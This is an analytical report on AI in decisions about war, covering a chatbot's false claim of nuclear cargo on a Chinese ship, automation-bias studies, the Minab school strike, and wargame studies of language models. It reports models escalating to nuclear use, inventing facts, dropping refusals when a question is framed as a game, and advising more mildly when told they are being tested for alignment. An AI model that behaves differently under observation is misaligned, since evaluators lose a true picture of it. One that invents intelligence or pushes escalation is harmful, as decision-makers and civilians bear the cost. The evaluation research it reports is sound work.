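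CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The analyst's question and the chatbot's exact answer are also not publicly known. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear components or misread an item with both civilian and military uses. Its answer may also have included a qualifier such as "possibly" that the analyst removed or that was lost in the second use of AI. Each would be a failure at a different step, and better labels would not prevent the loss of a qualifier.

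People caught the mistake in time, which could be a reason to trust human control, but they caught it very late, and CNN's account does not explain what made them look. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also described similar earlier errors. Outsiders can't tell how many such errors people have caught, and uncaught errors are unlikely to become news stories about AI.

### Three kinds of complexity

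Assaad and Williams argue that mistakes like this are hard to prevent and to trace because AI adds three kinds of complexity to decisions about war.

Interactive and nonlinear complexity comes from the connections between a system's parts, which include sensors, code, outside networks and the questions users type. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. An error in one part can spread to others, and its effects may be far larger than the error and appear far from it. According to CNN, one wrong identification of a cargo ended with military aircraft in the air.

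Software complexity comes from the way these models learn. Their outputs depend on statistical patterns, so even their developers cannot fully predict them, and it is often hard to tell why a model gave a particular answer. Assaad and Williams call this a loss of knowledge. Leaders deciding to use force must justify a war legally and morally, which is difficult if they can't explain where a central claim came from. Without that explanation, people may also trust the system too much or too little. Training could help them judge when to rely on it, but it would require realistic examples of the start of a war, and there are few.

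Assaad and Williams also say that a system's unpredictability stays within the limits of its purpose and capabilities. This is reassuring for a narrow tool, since software that finds launchers in photographs may miss one but will not generate plans for military action. It is much less reassuring for a general chatbot, which can answer a question about a ship's cargo list and then draft a plan to seize the ship.

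Dynamic complexity comes from speed and scale. AI spreads and changes faster than regulators and safety engineers can adapt, and developers reuse data from other places and years even after the politics have changed. A command might carefully test a threat-assessment tool in July and find in September that the supplier has replaced its model, so the July results would be a poor guide to the new model's mistakes.

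This conceptual argument is about an imaginary system, so it cannot show how often real ones fail. Human staffs are complex too, and the Kaiser could not easily check in 1914 whether Moltke was right about the trains. Software has one advantage over a staff. An engineer can change a single label or weight, run the same case again and see whether the recommendation changes. A staff can't rerun a case this way, because officers who have already argued for a plan remember doing so. The test works less well with a language model, which may answer the same question differently the second time.

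### The people who connect developers to users

Much depends on who puts the parts together. Dennis Müller, Maurice Chiodo and Mitja Sienknecht, who study AI in decisions on war, call these people integrators. Integrators connect the developers who build a system with the users who work with its output. They fit the system into an existing organisation, explain its limits to the users and tell the developers what the users need.

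In the ship example, the developers might know that the 2 per cent false-alarm rate came from tests in one quiet strait. The users, watching a crowded strait in wartime, see only a red mark on a map. An integrator who understands both the tests and the strait is best placed to notice that the figure no longer applies. The same person may choose which data the system receives, the probability at which the red mark appears, and whether a list of options must include doing nothing. These choices affect how often a commander hears that force is needed, even though they look like technical settings.

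Large systems such as Maven require a lot of this work, far more than general chatbots, because someone has to connect all their data feeds. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a memo on the Pentagon's AI strategy that promised to put leading models "directly in the hands" of its staff, including for classified work. The article also cites officials who told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards.

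Pentagon principles require military AI to be traceable and reliable, but Schuler notes CNN's finding that there is no single standard for verifying AI output. An analyst with a chatbot may therefore have to act as the integrator without training for the job, and perhaps without knowing it exists. In CNN's account of the Chinese ship, one analyst supplied the data, asked the question, accepted the answer and used AI to write the report.

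## How often people overrule a machine's advice

The officers who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship overruled a machine's finding at the last moment, but people who can refuse advice don't always do so. An adviser's formal status shows who may refuse its advice, but not how much the advice influences the decision. That influence depends on how much the decision would change if the advice changed.

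Suppose two generals each decide whether to approve strikes, with advice from software. The trusting general approves nine in ten strikes that the software recommends and one in ten similar strikes that it advises against. The stubborn general approves five in ten either way. Both are humans in the loop and the software is formally an adviser to both, but its advice nearly determines the trusting general's decisions and has no effect on the stubborn general's. Which general is behaving sensibly depends on how often the software is right.

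A general who trusts machines too readily risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias leads people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite risk, for a stubborn general, is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement.

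People can die when operators wrongly reject a machine's advice or wrongly accept it. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. A habit of distrusting machines would therefore be no safeguard. Trusting them is also risky, because a long run of good advice makes bad advice harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

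### Cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a little course credit. The comparison group came from an earlier run of the same experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. They had surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and China. The new study used only the 702 who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

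Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds per round. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and they randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

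The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the civilians did. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of rounds, against 9.0 per cent for civilians. The AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians.

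These percentages seem to be shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them. That makes roughly 520 rounds, close to the paper's count of 516. If about half of the advice was wrong, cadets followed roughly 8 per cent of the wrong advice and civilians 18 per cent. The paper's statistical model, which covers only wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI, gives almost the same figures.

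A bigger problem with the 44.4 per cent figure is that it apparently counts cadets as not following the AI even when they had already given the right answer, heard the same answer from the AI, and so had nothing to change. The figure therefore doesn't show that cadets rejected nearly half of the good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

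Cadets were also better at the task, and people who are good at something need advice less. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The difference between the groups remained after an adjustment for practice scores, although five rounds measure skill only roughly. More encouragingly, cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while civilians switched about as often for either. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

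The 2024 study suggests one explanation for the cadets' caution. Across its full sample, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. Cadets may know enough about AI to avoid this overconfidence. The survey included two hard quiz questions about AI, and 33 of the 236 cadets answered both correctly, compared with 25 of the original 9,000 adults. But the adults took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. Knowledge of AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice in the statistical model, so some other trait of the people who apply to West Point may explain the result.

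These results concern identification, and participants did not have to decide whether to shoot. In each easy round, they could find the right answer by looking at the guide. The study shows how often people give way when a machine contradicts something they can see for themselves, but a head of government who receives a forecast of war has no such guide to check it against.

### Officers' trust in AI for strategy

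Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, asked about decisions closer to that level. The October 2023 survey covered officers at the Army War College in Pennsylvania and the Naval War College in Rhode Island, from whom the United States will draw its future generals and admirals. Each officer read one of five scenarios. Four described an AI system used for either tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic decisions about the whole war, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth, a baseline, did not specify the type of decision or oversight. Officers then rated their trust in the system and support for it from one to five.

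Strategic AI lowered the officers' trust by 18.8 per cent compared with the baseline when it was under machine oversight, and by 10.5 per cent when it was under human oversight. The smaller drop is less certain because it was statistically significant on only one of Lushenko's two tests.

The officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight more than any other kind, and more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept such systems because the services are building their plans for future wars around them. If so, an officer might follow a system's advice while privately doubting it, and a survey of trust would overstate how often officers reject a system's advice. Officers who worried about losing an AI arms race trusted the systems more, and better-educated officers trusted them less.

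The sample was not representative of the American military, and Lushenko expected these experienced officers to be more sceptical than junior ones. Their answers also predate the systems now in use. Of the surveys, this one comes closer to the question of whether to use force, because strategy includes deciding what a war is for. But it recorded opinions about hypothetical systems, and no officer had to accept or reject an actual recommendation.

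### Two exercises at the Army War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises in which staff officers received real recommendations. In one, on 18 July 2025, a team on an army staff course was playing a wargame set in the Pacific. The team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had at first discouraged its use because of problems in earlier exercises. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan.

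The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one player defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They blame automation bias and anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see.

The players were deciding how to fight rather than whether to use force, and most of the team apparently saw the flaw eventually. One officer's deference can't establish how often people defer. No comparison team worked from a human planner's draft, and a confident colonel with a bad plan might have influenced the players just as strongly.

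The other exercise, on 1 July 2025, was closer to a decision to use force. Army officers training as strategists had to propose an American policy in response to a Chinese cyber attack. This is the only case here in which people had AI advice on how their country should respond to an attack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation.

That is only slightly reassuring. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report how many students took part or exactly what the AI recommended. The students might have proposed an even milder response if they had never seen the recommendation. They were also in a classroom, where nobody would blame them for restraint if China attacked again.

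Neither the students nor the AI brought up Taiwan, though the exercise's lead facilitator thought they should have considered it. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that the model cannot reason beyond its data. But the students missed Taiwan too, and the facilitator thought this was because it had dropped out of the news. A simpler lesson is that people find it much easier to reject what a recommendation contains than to notice what it leaves out. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the model, GPT-4o, is well behind those of late 2026.

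### What makes refusal costly

People in these studies faced few consequences for rejecting the machine's advice. In a war, rejecting it can have serious consequences, many of them caused by delay. Approving a recommendation takes a moment, whereas checking it may mean waiting for a new satellite image while the target drives away. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with an invented scene that shows how a countdown makes waiting feel like a mistake. An officer has 60 seconds to authorise a strike and cannot reach the unit that could confirm the threat.

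The work of refusing also adds up when there are many recommendations, as there must have been behind the roughly 340 strikes a day in Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven also picked the unit best placed to attack each target and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An officer who refuses at that point has to undo a finished plan and perhaps explain why, with hundreds more waiting. Early reports from Gaza described officers approving suggestions from Israel's Lavender system within seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think this account was probably wrong and that commanders had chosen to accept less certain targets.

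Logging officers' decisions may also discourage them from overruling the system. Suppose an officer rejects a recommended strike on a launcher, and the launcher kills twenty soldiers the next day. The log will show that the system flagged the launcher and that the officer rejected the strike. If the officer approves the strike and it kills civilians, the blame can be spread over the software, the data and everyone else who approved it. Psychologists have found that people usually blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which should make refusal safer for an officer's career. A log weakens that protection by recording the refusal as a decision under the officer's name. How much this affects officers' decisions in practice is unknown.

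Political leaders rarely have to decide whether to go to war, and they have advisers who can challenge the software. But they also get little practice at telling when it is wrong, and they can be blamed later for setting aside a warning. In August 2001 President George W. Bush received an intelligence brief headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Although it recommended no particular action, its publication in 2004 caused a major political controversy. A future leader who ignored a system's forecast of a 90 per cent chance of attack would expect at least as much trouble, and might order a strike partly to avoid it.

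### A thousand recommendations

A hypothetical case shows how hurry can affect review. Software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers with enough time catch 40 per cent of the errors, so they stop 20 and pass 30. Hurried reviewers catch 10 per cent, so they stop 5 and pass 45. A person approves every strike either way, but the hurried reviewers let through 15 more mistakes.

An outsider would find it hard to see that difference. If neither group rejects any correct targets, the careful reviewers approve 98 per cent of the recommendations and the hurried ones 99.5 per cent. Both rates look like rubber-stamping, but either could also come from diligent people with an excellent system. To judge the reviewers, an outsider would have to know which recommendations were wrong, as the researchers at West Point did.

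Frequent refusal does not prove good judgement either. Suppose the careful reviewers also reject 38 (4 per cent) of the 950 correct targets. They now overrule the software 58 times and are mistaken in most of those cases. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the harm from a wrong strike compares with the harm from a missed one.

Better software can let more errors through for a while. If an upgrade reduces the errors from 50 to 40, and the reviewers then relax and catch only 10 per cent, 36 errors get through instead of 30. The errors must fall to about 33 before the relaxed reviewers do as well as the careful ones did. If they fall to 10, only 9 get through, and fewer people die by mistake even though the reviewers pay less attention. Vigilance matters because it prevents errors, so a sufficiently accurate machine could justify less of it.

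The calculation assumes that reviewers can see what is wrong. If the error is in an old database and reviewers check the recommendation against that same database, even careful ones will approve it.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore). Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, recorded at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and 95 wounded.

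The school used to be inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. A wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

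American records still listed the site as military. An analyst had written a note about the school in 2019, but it went unread. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* explains that the official target data came from a 1980s database that people update by hand. Its AI-backed replacement was years behind schedule. Before the war, analysts had thousands of records to update. They started with moving targets and immediate threats to American forces, and never reached the base beside the school.

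On 7 July CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. According to Harici's account of the report, the commanders wanted to "speed things up", and a senior officer had to approve every target before it went on a strike list. Two of CNN's three sources said that ignoring the warnings directly contributed to the attack on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) quotes one source as saying officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened.

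If these sources are right, people at Minab overruled an automated warning to check again, which would have taken time, and went ahead with the target. This resembles algorithm aversion because they rejected a correct output, but the reported motive was haste, and there is no sign that anyone distrusted the warning. A count of how often officers overrule their software would still include this case as an exercise of human judgement.

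The Bloomberg investigation, published in September, also describes the opposite error. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. The Minab site went into the system with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions, though Torpey says it is unclear why they thought it would. They may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the data was sound. That would be an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure because it always gave participants some advice before letting them change an answer.

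Both accounts can be true. The warnings were in the databases where staff developed targets, and people working later in Maven may never have seen them. Public reporting doesn't show whether the same officers ignored one system and trusted the other.

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that some insiders blamed people alone. It added that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with older ones. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets.

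The original error could have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after targeting databases had failed to record the embassy's move. At Minab, the software may have added speed and a false sense that something had checked the list. Torpey reports that work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Supporters of such systems say that they make strikes more precise, but Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence for this in Maven's case.

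Political choices also left less time to check targets. Bloomberg's sources said that the administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and that the pace reduced the time for further confirmation. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. One person checking the first day's 1,000 targets for 24 hours without sleep would have had 86 seconds per target, while ten people would have had about 14 minutes. Staff had chosen many of the targets earlier, so better-staffed teams could have started checking sooner, but nobody from any civilian-harm team looked at the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

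The preliminary military inquiry found that American forces had hit the school by accident while attacking the base next door, probably because of outdated information. The Pentagon had published no findings when the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack more than 120 days later. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said that nobody might ever be able to say what had happened.

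A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions that month. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The claim that the record was outdated is therefore well supported, but the accounts of bypassed warnings and over-reliance on Maven still rest on anonymous sources.

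Palantir has since added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies already. They should help users who wrongly assumed that Maven was making such checks. They will help less when a commander is in a hurry, because senior officers approved the targets before the strike despite database warnings about old intelligence, according to CNN.

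## What language models recommend in simulated crises

The danger of deferring to a language model depends partly on what it recommends. No public record exists of a model advising a government on whether to go to war, so researchers put models in simulated crises and record what the models choose.

### How a simulated crisis works

The researcher writes a scenario, such as the launchers at the border, and gives the model a role, perhaps head of government or adviser. The model picks from a menu of actions, such as a protest, a ceasefire offer or an air strike. Some tests end there. In others, a program works out the consequences and reports them to the model, which then chooses again, turn after turn. The rival state may follow a script, or a second model may play it.

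Researchers usually assign each action an escalation score beforehand. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) uses 30 actions, scored from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for sending all forces back to where they started, to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The researcher chooses the distances between scores, and even the order is debatable. For example, Payne scores a threat to destroy cities at 850 and an actual nuclear strike on a military target at 450.

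In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* makes the stronger claim that all five models were willing to recommend nuclear weapons, and quotes part of GPT-4's explanation: "We have it! Let's use it." Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered the models' answers.

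### Payne's 21 games

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set three newer models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the models led two nuclear-armed rivals loosely based on the Cold War superpowers.

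In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The side whose action scored higher generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the scores, and a large enough lead won the game. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores.

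Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, but never chose one. The mildest action they took was returning all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be as little as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

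GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. In games without one, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it won six out of eight, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning). An official who tested it only in crises without a deadline would have thought it a very restrained adviser.

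The models' explanations mostly described nuclear weapons as a means of bargaining. Claude justified one sharp escalation by saying that accepting the rival's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally". Its briefing already included the claim that backing down would trigger "a cascade of challenges globally", so Claude was repeating an assumption it had been given as a reason to escalate. Human staff can do this too, but a leader who reads such advice might mistake the repeated assumption for an independent judgment.

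GPT-5.2 described a late nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini threatened the rival's cities and wrote that "we either win together or perish together". In another game, Claude wrote that both sides were in a dangerous spiral but escalated anyway, because retreat would look weak.

### What the 95 per cent counts

The figure of 95 per cent counts games, and each game contained about 31 choices by the two sides together. Suppose each choice has a 9 per cent chance of being nuclear, independently of the others. The chance of at least one nuclear choice in a game is then:

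1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 0.95

A model could avoid nuclear weapons in ten choices out of eleven and still produce Payne's headline result. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, interprets Payne's chart as showing that even the most aggressive model took actions at or above the tactical threshold no more than 11 per cent of the time. Both ways of counting are useful, because one nuclear strike is enough for a catastrophe if the model has control, but a leader who receives 31 pieces of advice can reject the worst of them.

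Payne's category of tactical use also includes everything that scores 450 or more, including the two threats at 850 and 950. Under the rules, these threats had their full effect on territory only if someone had already used a nuclear weapon, and he reports three cases in which a side made such a threat without that full effect. Even if all three came from different games in which nobody ever used a nuclear weapon, 17 of the 21 games would still have included nuclear use.

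The LessWrong critique is mainly about accidents. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne's program sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, and never lowered one. This happened 46 times. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower action and the program raised it to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne discloses this, but he also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach the top of the escalation ladder, which his own account contradicts.

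The simulation's rules may explain some of the models' refusal to concede. If one side offered a ceasefire (−15) while the other launched a limited nuclear strike (450), the peaceful side lost territory because of the gap of 465. Neither side could get anything in return for a concession, whereas in 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by each agreeing to withdraw missiles. The number of dead also had no effect on who won.

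The scenarios also encouraged escalation. According to one, "success requires decisive nuclear action" before the opponent finished its preparations, and according to another, the state would lose its allies if it backed down. Only a version of the game in which a concession could benefit the state would show how much of the aggression came from the models. Still, a real staff might well write a brief that stresses how little time is left to act and the consequences of weakness. A model that escalates in response to such a brief would be a poor check on a staff that had already decided to escalate.

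### The same model in different tests

Payne's models played heads of state, who had to win, whereas an adviser can recommend waiting without having to take responsibility for the outcome. Two studies from August 2026 tested models as advisers instead and got almost opposite results.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made nine models the "strategic advisor" to a nuclear-armed state facing an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt said the leadership expected to win, and it mentioned neither civilians nor morality. Launching always guaranteed victory. In one version, the state was already winning easily, so a launch would kill people unnecessarily. GPT-5.2 still launched in every English run of that version, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

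Touchent presented the choice as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The game framing removed most of these refusals, although an adviser might refuse too. The framing may also have suggested to the models that nobody would really die.

The language in which the model reasoned also affected how often it launched. In the version where the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the same English prompt and launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English, but in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. With no instruction about reasoning, it launched in 40 per cent. Telling the model to reason in English therefore more than doubled the launch rate, although a careful user might give that instruction hoping for a more considered answer.

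Jensen and colleagues built a less extreme test. They work at the think tank CSIS and at Scale AI, which makes the Donovan system used at the Army War College. International relations experts wrote 76 crises based on strategic research and records of past disputes. Eight models recommended one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

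GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Reached the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state until a fixed last turn | Reached it in every game |
| Touchent | Advise a state that is safe from retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
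| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The rows count different things, so averaging them would be misleading. But the range is too wide for any single figure to describe GPT-5.2's tendency to use nuclear weapons. The task and its rewards seem to matter at least as much as the model.

Leo Keay's work, described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, also suggests that concrete scenarios produce less extreme results. Keay simulated a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a larger one in 2035. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side was close to losing in the theatre of war, and their use usually stayed limited. Stalemate was more common than victory. Keay gives no rates, so these results are hard to compare with Payne's. The findings matched Keay's conclusions from exercises with people, but this is less surprising because the model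 had received doctrine and lessons from wargames as source material.

### Five answers to one question

Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. On the crisis questions, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and in 11 per cent its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

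A leader who asks a model once would not see the other answers it might give if asked again. A staff officer who wants a particular answer could also keep asking until the model gives it. If a model recommends a strike in one run out of five, ten runs have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one recommendation to strike, which the officer could put in the brief. Human advisers disagree as well, but a leader can usually see when they do.

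A model that answers consistently does not necessarily recommend restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models, giving the same answer five times in 72 per cent of cases. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent.

Across the models, the share of nuclear threats or use also varied with the country being advised, from 10 per cent for the United States to 31 per cent for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and an adviser should know them. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the share by at most 8 percentage points.

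These results confirm that the models' behavior is unstable, as Rivera and colleagues found, and sensitive to the scenario, as Lamparth and colleagues found. They make it harder to generalize that language models escalate. Payne also found more consistent patterns than the 2024 work had suggested. Claude, for example, mostly did what it had announced when the stakes were low but often went further once they were high.

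Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute the escalation to the models' training text in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible and fits Touchent's result with Japanese. But training text cannot explain everything, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were presumably trained on many of the same books and gave opposite answers when a launch was pointless.

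Panda and Reddie also object that a game between models shows how models behave, not how people behave in a crisis. They are right, and this is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to predict a real war from such games. It matters less to a government considering an AI adviser, which needs to know how the model behaves.

### Willingness to start a war

Most of these tests begin in the middle of a confrontation, so they mainly show how far a model will escalate. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model would use force at all. Each of 20 models played a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war, and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. Each scenario included a low or high forecast for five factors: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each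 model rated all 32 combinations ten times.

The average rating was 20.7. Chupilkin then added one sentence at the start, telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, and the average fell to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing. The rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which factors most affected the ratings. The probability of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 with it. This was mostly because success and domestic support counted for less. The effect of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79 standard deviations of the ratings, while the effect of civilian deaths rose only from 0.81 to 0.88. Military deaths and economic cost also counted for less, so the models did not simply give more weight to the harm a war does.

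A defence ministry that tells a model it is in a safety test might therefore see milder advice than its commanders get later. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. The added sentence was unusually blunt, and a model might respond less to subtler signs of a test.

The low average is not very reassuring because it covers all 32 combinations, including wars with little chance of success and heavy civilian losses. It does not show how the models rated wars with better odds and fewer civilian losses. The only stated aim was to force another government to change its policy. The prompt did not say which policy, whether the war would be legal or what else the leader could try. A sensible adviser would want to know all this before giving any number above zero, but the format required the models to give a number immediately.

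### Models and students

To say that a model is too aggressive, we need to know what people would do with the same information. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of MBA students who had taken part in four simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models received the same briefings and menus of options as the students.

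In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, which the wildfire exercise did not have, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. This was hardly better than chance, since each menu had three to six options and picking at random would match the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

The models' disagreement with the students doesn't make the models wrong, and another group of students might have disagreed with the first just as often. Students are also a weak substitute for a cabinet. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalating as a crisis develops isn't unique to models.

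The models mostly explained their actions in terms of cooperation, stability and reducing risk, even as those actions grew more severe. Another language model, GPT-4o, sorted the explanations into categories, though people checked a sample. If the finding is right, a minister who reads the reasoning more closely than the recommendation could think the advice is milder than it is.

### A better test

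A better test of the border crisis would first make it possible for restraint to work. In some versions the launchers would be there for an exercise and be withdrawn after a week, and in others they would fire. If the attack always comes, doing nothing always loses, and the test can't distinguish a reckless adviser from a perceptive one. The options should also include requesting another satellite image, consulting an ally and making an offer with conditions. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their crises, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

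Each question needs many runs. If a model recommends a strike one time in ten, five runs will miss this 59 per cent of the time and thirty runs only 4 per cent. The model should be told that the scenario is a test in some runs but not in others. The scoring should cover more than escalation, because a lawful defence can score higher on escalation than an unlawful threat. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) partly does this by checking whether models avoid choices that violate norms in a military crisis.

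A ministry would also need to repeat the tests as models change. Chupilkin's September paper covered 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but none of the three that Payne had tested by February. Jensen and colleagues add that a model connected to an organisation's own documents and instructions may behave differently from the same model alone, so a ministry should test the version its staff use.

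Human players should get the same briefing, menu of actions and time as the model, and enough groups should play to show how much people disagree. Comparing models with past crises is easier. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares models' actions with a database of how states behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. But the leaders of those states had different information from the models and faced real consequences.

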